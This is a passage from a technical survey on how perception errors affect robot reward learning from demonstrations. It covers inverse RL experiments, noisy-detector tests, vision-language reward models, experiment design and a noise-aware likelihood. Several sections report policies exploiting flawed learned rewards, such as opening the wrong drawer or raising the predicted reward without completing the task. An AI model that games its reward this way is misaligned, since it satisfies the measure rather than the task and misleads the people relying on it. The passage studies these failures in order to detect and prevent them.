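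Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some uses of segmentation need little precision. In the first of two training rounds, RoboLongR cuts each demonstration into equal parts, regardless of what the robot is doing. In the second, it moves the cuts to where its predicted progress changes sharply, which may not match the real steps either. The success rate was 28.8% after one round and 31.8% after two, though the second round also added training and changed the progress targets. Cutting at broad task stages instead gave 29.8%. But RoboLongR uses these cuts only to create examples with segments in the wrong order. In Goo and Niekum's method, the segments define what each reward is for, so a misplaced boundary affects the reward more directly.

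Other recent methods also combine order and segmentation. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) introduced REDS, which learns from demonstrations already divided into subtasks and encourages later frames to score higher. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) uses no subtasks and rewards a policy when the order a vision-language model infers for its frames matches their actual order. It compares the two orders within windows of time. Short windows put too much weight on local consistency, while long ones can blur the structure of a task that doesn't progress steadily. Medium-sized windows were the most stable.

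*GORDON* (2026) reverses Goo and Niekum's sequence. It first learns a reward from how close the objects in a scene are to their final arrangement in the demonstrations, then uses the rise and fall of that reward to find the subtasks. Segmentation errors therefore cannot affect the initial reward. However, errors in perceiving the objects can distort the reward and therefore misplace the subtask boundaries.

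## What do experiments with noisy object and state inputs find?

A misread object or position can corrupt the demonstrations from which the learner infers a reward, the inputs to the reward function while the robot practises, or the inputs to the trained policy. A method that tolerates errors in one of these places may fail when they occur in another.

Suppose a vision system misreads 1% of frames at random. If a tenth of the onions are blemished and the errors affect the demonstrations, the worker will appear to bin 92% of the onions labeled blemished instead of 100%. The inferred preference will be slightly too weak but in the right direction.

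Suppose the demonstrations are perfect, but the same system rewards the robot at the first frame in which the onion looks sorted. With a 1% chance of error per frame, the chance of at least one false reward over 100 frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so a robot that does nothing would be rewarded in most attempts. If the system only supplies inputs to a finished policy, a misread frame usually causes one poor movement, which the robot can correct at the next frame.

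A better camera helps immediately if the perception errors were only in the policy's inputs, but if they were in the demonstrations or the training reward, the robot has already learned from them and must be retrained.

### Replacing detectors with hand labels

One way to measure the effect of perception errors is to run a learner on both the output of real detectors and labels made by people. Rhinehart and Kitani (2016) did this in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using video from hat-mounted cameras. The wearers followed scripts of daily activities in two homes, two offices and a laboratory, such as fetching a snack from the kitchen and eating it at the dining table.

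The program DARKO describes a camera wearer's state by their position, the objects in their hands and the type of place where they last stopped. It treats each stop as a goal and then updates the reward with maximum-entropy IRL, which adjusts the reward's weights so that the predicted behaviour is closer to the recorded behaviour. DARKO uses the reward to forecast where the wearer will go next. Its score is the average probability it gives to the true goal.

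The stop detector was 62% to 73% accurate, depending on the scene, and the object recogniser was 56% to 71% accurate. The table shows DARKO's scores with both detectors, with hand labels for objects only, and with hand labels for objects and stops.

| Scene | Detected goals and objects | Detected goals, labelled objects | Labelled goals and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.524 | 0.614 | 0.851 |
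| Home 2 | 0.378 | 0.395 | 0.683 |
| Office 1 | 0.667 | 0.644 | 0.700 |
| Office 2 | 0.392 | 0.625 | 0.666 |
| Lab 1 | 0.473 | 0.709 | 0.880 |
| Average | 0.487 | 0.597 | 0.756 |

Hand labels raised the average score by 0.27. Correct objects account for about 0.11 of this and correct goals for the other 0.16, but the split varies widely. Nearly all the improvement came from the objects in Office 2 and from the goals in Home 2.

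Office 1's scores with detectors and with hand labels are not comparable, so the very small drop between them doesn't show that perception errors had little effect. Guessing evenly among the known goals scored 0.233 with the detectors and 0.154 with hand labels, evidently because the detectors had found fewer goals, which made the forecast easier.

A goal detector's accuracy also did not reliably predict its effect on forecasting. Rhinehart and Kitani tried a second detector, which recognised types of room instead of stops. In Home 1 it was 93% accurate, against 62% for the stop detector, yet with correct object labels its forecasting score was 0.438, against 0.614. The accuracy figure may mainly reflect whether the goals a detector reports are correct, and give too little weight to the goals it misses. In the other four scenes, the stop detector was both more accurate and more useful for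 forecasting.

Detector errors affected both the demonstrations from which DARKO inferred a reward and the state from which it made each forecast, so the gap of 0.27 doesn't isolate the effect of bad demonstrations on the reward. Logistic regression, which predicts the goal directly from the state and infers no reward, improved from an average of 0.40 to 0.62 with the same hand labels. Most of DARKO's gain could therefore have come from better inputs and a better list of goals.

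In another respect, the experiment understates the errors of a full pipeline. The object recogniser worked on stretches of video that people had already marked as containing a pick-up or a release, so it could misidentify the object but not miss the event. Both versions also estimated the wearer's position from the video, so the "perfect" version still contained position errors. The detectors date from 2016, and better ones would presumably narrow the gap, though how much would depend on the scene.

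Rhinehart and Kitani also added false goals to the hand-labelled data, numbering from 10% to 90% of the real ones, and gave them confidence scores of around 0.1. DARKO forecast better when it used these scores to discount doubtful goals than when it treated every goal as certain, and the difference was far too consistent over 225 paired runs to be chance. This was a favourable test because the false goals had low confidence scores. If a detector gave false goals high scores, DARKO would not discount them.

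### Random and repeated errors in the demonstrations

Perdikis's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (2023), compared errors that vary between demonstrations with errors shared by all of them. Perdikis used maximum-entropy IRL on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one. For each type and level of noise, he generated 200 demonstrations, inferred a reward and checked whether the best policy under that reward reached the goal. He repeated this 100 times.

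| Type of noise | What changes in the demonstrations | Highest level | Runs that failed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random events | At each step, the expert may take a random action | 80% of steps | None below 70%; 2 of 100 at 70%; 17 of 100 at 80% |
| Random bias | Some actions get the wrong probability in some states, the same way in all 200 demonstrations | 40% of state–action pairs | Some even at 5%; more from 15% upwards |
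| Sparse noise | Some demonstrations contain a wrong action at about half their steps | 80% of demonstrations | None |

Random events leave the expert's best action the most common one, which helps explain why the learner tolerates them. The agent has four actions, so a random choice is right a quarter of the time. Even when 80% of steps are random, an expert with one best action takes it at 40% of steps and each of the others at 20%. With 200 demonstrations, the learner can detect that difference.

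Random bias gives the learner no such help, because all 200 demonstrations contain the same distortion. It also produced the most failures, even though it changed the inferred reward least. The reward differed from the one inferred from clean demonstrations by at most about 35%, compared with 120% under random events. This illustrates Skalse and Abate's objection that the distance between two rewards is a poor guide to behaviour. Perdikis allowed the policy 25,000 steps to cross 25 squares, so a policy that failed was stuck. One possible cause is a small false reward in the wrong square, as with the robot that never stopped inspecting its onion.

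All this noise was in the expert's actions, so the experiment does not measure tolerance of perception errors. The result for random events applies best to an action recogniser that picks wrong labels at random, and does not apply to wrong object labels, which can reverse a preference at much lower error rates. The result for random bias suggests that cameras that make the same mistake in every recording could cause problems, although the thesis covers only one small grid and one algorithm.

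*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations* (Shrestha, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Southern Mississippi, found that adversarial IRL performed worse when the observations in the demonstrations were noisy. Adversarial IRL is a widely used method that trains a reward and a policy together. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's recorded behaviour from the policy's, and the classifier's output determines the reward, so the policy learns to earn more reward by behaving more like the expert.

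When only the expert's data are noisy, the classifier can distinguish the expert from the learner by the noise instead of the behaviour. For example, if a camera makes the expert's hand appear to tremble, steadiness becomes a sign of the learner, and the reward starts to favour trembling. This may or may not have caused the decline in Shrestha's experiments.

Shrestha then combined adversarial IRL with two existing techniques for learning hidden states from sequences, and tested the combinations in four standard simulated environments. They were effective at recovering the reward despite the noise, but less effective at reproducing the expert's behaviour. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) describes a related approach that learns how the observations depend on the true states.

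### Errors in the signals that the reward reads

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GENFLOWRL*, tested a reward that depends on tracking objects throughout training. Their system looks at the first image of a scene and a description of the task, and predicts how points on the object should move. As the robot practises, a tracker follows 128 points on the real object, and the robot earns more when their motion matches the prediction:

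R = 1 − clip((observed motion − predicted motion)² / C, 0, 1).

Here C sets how much mismatch the reward tolerates, and "clip" keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. The system summarises the motion as the average shift and rotation of the points. Averaging 128 points would make independent errors about 11 times smaller. But if an error moved all the points together, the reward would be highest for putting the object in the wrong place.

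Yu and colleagues added two kinds of error to the predicted motion. "Gaussian" error is a random walk, so it builds up along the path. "Drift" error moves the end of the path away from the correct endpoint. The table gives success rates in per cent on five simulated tasks.

| Added error | Pick and place | Pour | Open cabinet | Fold cloth | Pivot peg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
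| Gaussian ×1 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Gaussian ×4 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| Gaussian ×2, drift ×1 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 86 |
| Gaussian ×2, drift ×2 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 65 | 75 | 77 |

Quadrupling the Gaussian error lowered performance by 3 points on average, while doubling the drift with the Gaussian error unchanged lowered it by 9. This fits the idea that displaced goals are worse than wobbly paths, but the two multipliers are on different scales, so the table cannot show which kind of error does more harm at the same size in pixels.

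All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per entry. If so, many of the differences within a task amount to a single trial. Pooled over the five tasks, the drop from 90% to 77% is larger than chance would usually produce (z ≈ 2.5), but the drops to 86% are not.

The system had several advantages in this test. Its predictions were imperfect before anyone added noise, and Yu and colleagues credit its robustness partly to training on motion that already contained errors. The simulator also gave the reward correct information about how close the gripper was to the object and whether the task was complete. A robot that relied on a camera to judge completion would lack that safeguard.

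A more basic difficulty in interpreting the table is that Yu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the policies with the added errors or only tested the existing ones. The policy takes the predicted motion as an input and is also rewarded for following it, so with retraining the errors would have affected both the inputs and the reward. If they only tested the existing policies, the experiment measures the effect of errors in the inputs, not in the training reward.

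The same paper also tests the effect of real prediction errors instead of artificial ones, by comparing the system's performance with motion taken from expert demonstrations and with motion that the model generated. The average success rate was 97% with the expert motion and 90% with the generated motion. The rate for Im2Flow2Act, which learns to follow predicted motion by imitation and does not practise with a reward, fell from 88% to 69%. The two methods' declines differed most in cloth folding, where Yu and colleagues' system fell from 95% to 80% and Im2Flow2Act from 90% to 35%.

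Practice probably explains some of this. A robot that trains with imperfect predictions and still finds out whether it completed the task can learn when not to follow them. But the two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much practice alone contributed.

### When a detector helps with training and then disappears

A vision system can also affect training even if the finished policy uses none of its outputs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robots to look for things they could not yet see, such as a toy hidden among clutter. In the search tasks, the policy receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. During training, a second network called a critic also receives extra information, such as the output of an object detector or a mask outlining the target.

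The critic estimates the advantage A of each recorded action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour. The policy then learns to copy recorded actions, giving each one a weight of

exp(A / β),

where a smaller β makes the policy more selective. (This β is a setting of the training method, not the one in the Boltzmann rule.) If a false detection makes an action look better by an amount β, the policy gives it 2.7 times as much weight as it should. An empty shelf that the detector often mistakes for a toy would in this way become a place that the robot likes to search. Removing the detector after training does not remove the habit.

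Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such extra information may be noisy in the real world. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on eight tasks, so any errors in the information did not cancel its benefit. These results don't show how much better the robots would have searched with perfect information.

Comparing tasks with many and few mislabelled rewards would not settle this either, because the eight tasks also differ in the robot, the sensors, the reward, the number and quality of the demonstrations and the length of training. A robot trained on poor reward labels could search better than one trained on good labels if its object was easier to spot or it had fewer places to look. The search score gives credit for bringing the target into view, approaching it and staying fixed on it, so two robots can also lose points for different reasons. To isolate the effect of mislabelling,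 a researcher would have to keep one task fixed, corrupt a known share of its reward labels and retrain the robot at each error rate.

### Errors in what the policy sees

The clearest contrast between random and systematic errors in a policy's inputs comes from an experiment with a robot hand. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 22-joint hand to cap a bottle and a marker and to insert a plunger into a syringe, without a second arm or anything to hold the parts still. The fingers often hide the parts from the camera, so the estimated positions are unreliable just when precision matters.

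The policy receives the position of each part, the direction of its axis and the angles of the hand's joints. It has a memory, so it can combine readings over time. Pei and colleagues trained it in simulation with random errors in the positions, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre along each coordinate axis. They wrote the reward formula themselves, based on the distance and angle between the parts. Under that formula, two parts that are perfectly aligned except for a sideways gap of 1 centimetre earn only about a third of the maximum reward.

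They then tested the policy with random errors of 3 centimetres, three times the training level, and performance stayed above 60% on both tasks. Next they added an offset to the random errors that stayed constant throughout each attempt, as a badly calibrated camera would produce. On the syringe task, larger offsets reduced performance below that of a policy trained without vision, which had only the joint angles.

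The policy's memory is a plausible explanation. The hand acts 15 times a second, so averaging one second of independent readings would reduce a random error of 3 centimetres to about 0.8 centimetres if the parts barely moved, but it would not reduce a constant offset. The policy had also been trained on position readings that scatter around the truth, which prepared it better for random errors than for a constant offset.

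The policy without vision is a useful baseline because it shows when using a camera gives worse results than using none. Whether this happens depends on the task as well as the error. Pei and colleagues found that tasks differed in how much they needed vision, and that removing it hurt performance particularly on the bottle task. When a hand can do much of a task by touch, the policy without vision performs better, so a smaller offset is enough to make the policy with vision do worse than the baseline.

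## What can a test with noisy inputs establish, and what can it not?

The robot hand that Pei and colleagues trained could handle random position errors of 3 centimetres, but a large enough constant offset made it worse at the syringe task than a hand without vision. If they had tested only random errors, they might have concluded that the hand could work well with a poor camera. A noise test supports conclusions only about the kind and amount of error it includes, and real vision systems often make other kinds of error.

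### Four test designs

| Design | Example | What a result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace vision outputs with hand labels | Rhinehart and Kitani's activity forecasts | How much the system would gain from labels as good as a person's | Which errors cause the loss, or how much a slightly better detector would help |
| Add synthetic noise | Parac and Ardon's flipped labels | The effect of one kind of error at known rates | The effect of a real detector with the same error rate |
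| Use a real detector's errors at one level | Goo and Niekum's arm | Whether the method works with that detector on that task | How much worse the detector could get before the method failed |
| Vary a real detector's quality | Soans and colleagues' two ways of tracking patrollers | Whether better perception led to better behaviour over the range tested | Whether the number of errors or the kind of error made the difference |

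Testing real detectors of varying quality comes closest to showing whether a better detector is worth paying for. But detectors of different quality also make different kinds of mistakes. A weak one may miss every small object, while a better one misses them only when a hand hides them.

Researchers can use manual labels to help find the cause of a performance loss by restoring only some of them. For instance, they could correct the labels only in frames where the worker's hand covers the onion. If this recovers most of the lost performance, occlusion is the main problem.

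### Errors that come in runs

Synthetic tests often flip each label independently, but real missed detections cluster, because an object that is out of sight in one frame is usually still out of sight in the next. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) studied this difference in simulated driving, without reward learning. A car followed another vehicle to a red light while a program hid that vehicle from the driving software for stretches of varying length. The length of these stretches affected collisions much more than the share of frames in which the software could see the vehicle, and raising that share above about 75% made no further difference.

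*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine missed frames in a row. Suppose the detector misses 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of nine misses in a row somewhere in 1,000 frames is about 1%. If the detector still misses 30% of frames but each stretch of misses lasts 10 frames on average, the tracker will drop the object about 13 times in 1,000 frames.

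Pooled figures can also hide this problem. According to *PEM* (2023), statistics computed over hidden and visible objects together can misrepresent how well a perception system performs. In onion sorting, for example, a detector could be excellent during the long inspection but poor whenever the hand closes around the onion.

Which errors matter also depends on the situation. When a pedestrian walked across the road in Piazzoni and colleagues' simulation, errors in the pedestrian's position had little effect on safety. But when the tracker kept registering the pedestrian as a new object, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. In another test, a pedestrian stood in the road, and the car failed even with perfect perception. Without a noise-free condition, the researchers might have blamed perception errors for that failure.

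### Errors at the decisive moment

Suppose a worker handles an onion for 100 frames and places it during the last five. A detector that is wrong only in those five frames is 95% accurate, but it gets every placement wrong, and most of the reward features depend on placement. If a researcher instead flips 5% of labels at random, an average of only 0.25 of the five placement frames will be wrong.

Reward models that score video also tend to fail near the moment that decides whether the task succeeded. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model trained on robot data. The model gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put the toy, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

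Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, measured such errors on a task where a robot moves a can. They showed a vision-language model demonstration clips that stopped at different points. The model recognised every completed task, but it also reported success in 26.1% of the incomplete clips, often when the robot had only picked up the can.

Random errors at the same rate would be far less harmful. Suppose the vision system rewards a failure with probability f and misses a success with probability m, whatever the robot did. The average reward is then 1 − m for a success and f for a failure, so success is rewarded more as long as f + m is below 1. With f = 0.261 and m = 0, the average reward is still 0.74 higher for a success, and the robot's behavior cannot make a false reward for failure more likely. But when the false rewards come from picking up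 the can, the robot can get more of them by picking it up. The policy that Gumbsch and colleagues trained on this reward model struggled on the can task.

False rewards also seem to do more damage than missed ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false rewards reduced performance more in simulation. Gumbsch and colleagues later changed their model's instructions so that it reported no false successes on the demonstrations. The model then missed 31% of real successes, but the resulting policies were better. A test that measures only the overall error rate would not show this difference.

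### A threshold outside the tested range

On a belt with 10% blemished onions, the inferred preference reverses only when the detector's error rate exceeds 10%. A researcher who tests only a 5% error rate will miss the reversal and may conclude that the method is robust.

Testing two noise levels will not reveal a threshold if both lie on the same side of it. In the driving simulation, comparing 80% and 95% detection would have suggested that the detection rate doesn't matter. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether language model training has a similar threshold, a level of false and missed rewards beyond which learning collapses. In the simple case above, the threshold is f + m = 1, beyond which failures receive more reward on average than successes.

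### Labels that are not the truth

Experiments that compare detectors with "perfect" labels often rely on human annotators, who disagree about when actions begin and end. In *Trespassing the Boundaries* (2017), Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues asked five people to mark the same actions in first-person videos. The average overlap between two people's markings was 0.63. A different group with clearer rules about the phases of an action reached 0.83. Moltisanti and colleagues also found a 3-second clip and an 80-second clip with the same label, "cut pepper", in one existing dataset.

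A segmentation program with an overlap of 0.63 could therefore match one annotator about as closely as another person would. More recent datasets include checks for disagreement between annotators. *HD-EPIC* (2025) uses at least three annotators per action and measures how well their answers overlap, although its minimum agreement score is only 0.3.

Agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their labels are correct either. If every annotator marks placement as starting when the hand first moves towards the bin, their labels will agree and still include frames in which the worker is only carrying the onion. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* trains its reward model to match step labels, which it treats as the true reward. A close match shows the model has learned the labels, including any mistakes in them.

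### Many trials, few training runs

Many trials, like Goo and Niekum's 300 per target, cannot make up for having few training runs. Suppose success rates average 80% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing one policy 300 times estimates that average with a standard error of about 10 points. Testing ten separately trained policies 30 times each reduces the standard error to about 4 points with the same number of trials.

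The number of runs also limits the statistical evidence. A permutation test, a common choice, calculates how often randomly regrouping the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five runs per condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per condition it is 0.1, so the difference would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level even if every run in one condition scored higher than every run in the other.

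Training several policies on one inferred reward tests something different from inferring the reward several times. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran this kind of test on rewards it had corrected with human feedback. The corrected rewards generally worked with new random seeds, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the correction.

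### What the outcome measures hide

Computing inverse learning error (ILE) requires the true reward. ILE also adds up losses over all states, so a loss of 4.8 in one critical state gives the same ILE as a loss of 0.1 in each of the 48 onion states. An ILE value also applies to only one environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a learned reward that differed substantially from the true one but still trained a good policy in a small grid world. In a world with an object that destroyed the goal, the same reward would have sent the agent to that object.

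Task success can be measured on a real robot, but it does not show why an attempt failed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot may miss a cup because its estimate of the cup's position is out of date, its grip is unsuitable or its movement is late. A robot that has learned the wrong reward can also have a high success rate if the test includes no situation where the true and learned rewards lead to different actions.

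Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two rewards directly, without training a policy. It first removes harmless differences due to potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of situations. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The result depends on the sample, as a small example shows.

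| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Onion in the hand | 0 | 0 |
| Onion correctly sorted | 1 | 1 |
| Onion so close to the camera that it seems to be in the bin | 0 | 2 |

The demonstrations contain only the first two situations, so the EPIC distance over them is 0. If the close-up makes up 1% of the sample and the other two situations are equally common, the distance is 0.19. If all three are equally common, the distance is 0.71, the same as for two unrelated rewards. A robot that discovers the close-up will hold onions in front of the camera and never sort them.

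*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced EPIC, includes a reward called Mirage, designed to cause this problem. Mirage looked close to the true reward on samples from either a random policy or an expert, but far from it on a mixture of the two. EPIC was more stable for ordinary learned rewards, whose distances changed by less than a factor of two between samples and whose ranking stayed the same.

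EPIC can also exaggerate differences. Skalse and Abate note that another harmless change, moving reward between the possible next states of an action, can produce an EPIC distance close to 1. They use a distance from the STARC family instead. In experiments in *STARC* (2023), these distances tracked the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward more closely than EPIC did. But according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), some of the best-performing STARC distances require value functions, so they take much more computation.

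### How a policy finds the errors in a reward

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, so it favours behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose sorting an onion correctly is worth 1, and the robot can also try 1,000 useless behaviours worth 0. The reward model scores correct sorting accurately, but its errors on the useless behaviours are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The highest-scoring useless behaviour will get about 0.97, almost as much as correct sorting. With only ten useless behaviours, it would get about 0.46. The reward model therefore has to be more accurate when the policy can explore more behaviours.

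In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards from behaviour in simulated robot tasks, using examples with known rewards. When the labelled states did not cover every state a policy might reach, the network sometimes inferred "hackable" rewards, with false peaks where a policy could get stuck.

Picking up and placing an object was especially sensitive to missing data. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, the robot closed 78% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% under the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 states per task, it closed 2%. These scores also reflect ordinary inaccuracy, so they do not measure how often policies exploited the reward. Because the experiments used no images, they show that gaps in the data can make a reward exploitable even without perception errors.

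Policies also exploit learned rewards that use images. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a robot to assemble a nut using rewards from a vision-language model, the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never completed the task. They repeated this with five random seeds.

That failure is easy to notice if someone checks whether the task is complete. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found one that such a check can miss. A simulated robot had to open the middle of several drawers. Before the experiment, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further with different rewards. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are general models that score videos of robots.

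| Reward | Training runs | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards appear to have worked if one looks only at the success rate. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer but only to 10% with the true signal.

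Robometer's overall accuracy also hid how poorly it separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most other failed attempts made little progress and got low scores, and they were common enough to keep the average high.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for a policy that gains reward while staying close to its original behaviour:

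new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / λ),

where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and other failures about 0.18. If every attempt got the average score for its type and λ were 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. Training replaced low-scoring failures with both kinds of high-scoring outcome.

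The effect also depended on the scene. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. In one arrangement, training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes' positions, training reduced that rate from 18% to zero.

A reward model can pass one test and fail another. *Robometer* (2026) reported 18 correct detections of success and no false ones during reinforcement learning on a robot. That record is consistent with a false-detection rate of up to about 15%, and it applies only to the scenes in that test. In Luo and colleagues' drawer scenes, Robometer's success detector accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of real successes.

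### The case for simple tests

A simple test can isolate a cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer training but had the simulator return the other drawers to their original positions before scoring each attempt. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points. Rendering the scene again without moving the drawers back did not prevent the larger increase, so moving the wrong drawer must have been earning the reward.

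One clear failure can also refute a general claim. The simple belief tracker in Parac and Ardon's experiments never succeeded on the Logic task once 2% of labels were wrong, so it is not robust to label noise in general. Success would have been weaker evidence that it was robust, because real errors might cluster or favour one direction.

A small test can sometimes predict the result of a full training run. Before training, Luo and colleagues ran the original policy 120 to 512 times, labelled the outcomes and compared their scores. Each full training run took 5,040 attempts. In all nine of their studies, the comparison correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, although they made two of those predictions after training.

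### A stronger experiment

A simulated version of onion sorting could combine these designs. The simulator would supply exact labels and the true reward.

| Part of the experiment | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Onion sorting with 10% of onions blemished |
| Error types | Independent flips; flips in runs averaging 10 frames; flips during pick-up and placement; the same flips in every demonstration; a real detector's recorded errors |
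| Error levels | 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels |
| Entry points | Demonstrations only; training reward only; policy inputs only; all three |
| Training runs | 10 inferred rewards per condition, 2 policies per reward, 30 trials per policy |
| Held-out conditions | A new camera position; 5% and 30% of onions blemished; a decoy bin; perfect perception |
| Measures | ILE; task success; the rate of each type of failure; the gap between learned and true reward; EPIC distance on demonstrations, random behaviour and the trained policy's behaviour |

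Researchers could vary a real detector's error rate without changing its typical mistakes by starting with a poor detector and correcting randomly chosen runs of errors. They should correct whole runs because fixing single frames would break up the clusters of errors.

The test needs the 0% level because some exploits occur without perception error. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) argues that rewarding a robot for each increase in progress can encourage it to reach a nearly finished state and stay there. Tracking the gap between learned and true reward would show when a policy starts to exploit the learned reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward-oracle gap for models that handle images and text, and measures how often training leads to newly rewarded failures.

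The full design has 101 conditions and 2,020 policies, so at 5,040 attempts per policy it would need about 10 million simulated attempts. Researchers could reduce this by first running every condition in the 48-state onion model, which is quick to solve, and then using the full robot simulation only near the error levels where performance drops. They could also repeat a few of those conditions on a real robot, with at least three annotators labelling the footage.

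Even this design would miss small effects. If training runs vary by 10 points, it could reliably detect only differences of about 11 to 14 points or more between two conditions. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, and write down their predictions. One such prediction is that independent errors in the demonstrations' onion labels should reverse the inferred preference at an error rate of about 10%, or about 30% when 30% of onions are blemished.

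## Can the learner model its own perception errors?

A learner can account for perception errors when it infers the reward if it is given its vision system's error rates. It treats the labelled trajectory as evidence about the true trajectory, which it cannot observe. Many true trajectories could have produced the same labels, so the learner weights each one by how likely the demonstrator was to follow it and how likely the vision system was to output those labels for it.

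### Summing over what might have happened

Let o_t be the vision output at step t, and let O(s, a, o) be the observation model, the probability of output o when the true state is s and the true action is a. Suresh and Doshi write the likelihood of one recording as a sum over every possible true trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_n, a_n):

P(o₁, …, o_n | R) = Σ_τ Pr(s₁) π(a₁ | s₁; R) O(s₁, a₁, o₁) × T(s₁, a₁, s₂) π(a₂ | s₂; R) O(s₂, a₂, o₂) × … × T(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}, s_n) π(a_n | s_n; R) O(s_n, a_n, o_n).

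With a perfect vision system, O would be 1 for the recorded trajectory and 0 for all others, which gives the ordinary likelihood again.

The transition terms had no effect on the reward estimate in the ordinary likelihood, but here they help detect wrong labels. Suppose the worker appears to place an onion on the conveyor, and the next frame shows the onion in the bin. Either the action label or the location label must be wrong. If the action recogniser errs 10% of the time and the location label is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong action label is about twice as likely (0.1 × 0.95 against 0.9 × 0.05). If the current reward estimate also implies that the worker would bin this onion 90% of the time, the odds that the action label is the wrong one rise to 19 to 1.

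The learner's current estimate of the reward affects how it interprets the footage. This helps if the estimate is roughly right, but a bad initial estimate can make the learner treat correct labels as errors.

The onion task has 48 × 5 = 240 state–action pairs, so a recording of 135 steps has about 10³²¹ possible trajectories. The forward algorithm, a standard technique, sums their probabilities without listing them. At each step it stores one number for each state–action pair, the total probability of all partial trajectories that end there. Each step takes about 240 × 240 multiplications, so a whole recording takes about 8 million. The learner must repeat this for every reward it tries.

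### Correcting the onion labels

When 10% of onions are blemished and 30% of labels are flipped, a perfect sorter appears to bin only 21% of the onions labeled blemished. The full record is shown below as shares of all onions.

| | Labelled "bad" | Labelled "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker bins the onion | 7% | 3% |
| Worker returns it to the belt | 27% | 63% |

Take the first row, and call its two entries B and G. If x is the share of onions that were blemished and went into the bin, and y the share that were good and went into the bin, then

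B = (1 − e)x + ey and G = ex + (1 − e)y.

Solving for x gives

x = [(1 − e)B − eG] / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.3, x is 10%. The same calculation on the second row gives zero for blemished onions returned to the belt. The learner recovers the worker's rule exactly, even though most of the "bad" labels are false.

This works only if the learner has the right error rate. The next table shows what it would infer from the same record under other assumptions.

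| Assumed error rate (true rate 30%) | Inferred share of onions blemished | Inferred share of blemished onions that the worker bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 21% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 23% | 36% |
| 25% | 18% | 50% |
| 28% | 14% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 100% |

A learner that assumes a 20% perception error rate accounts for most of the actual rate but still infers the wrong preference. It has to assume a rate above 25% to get even the direction of the preference right.

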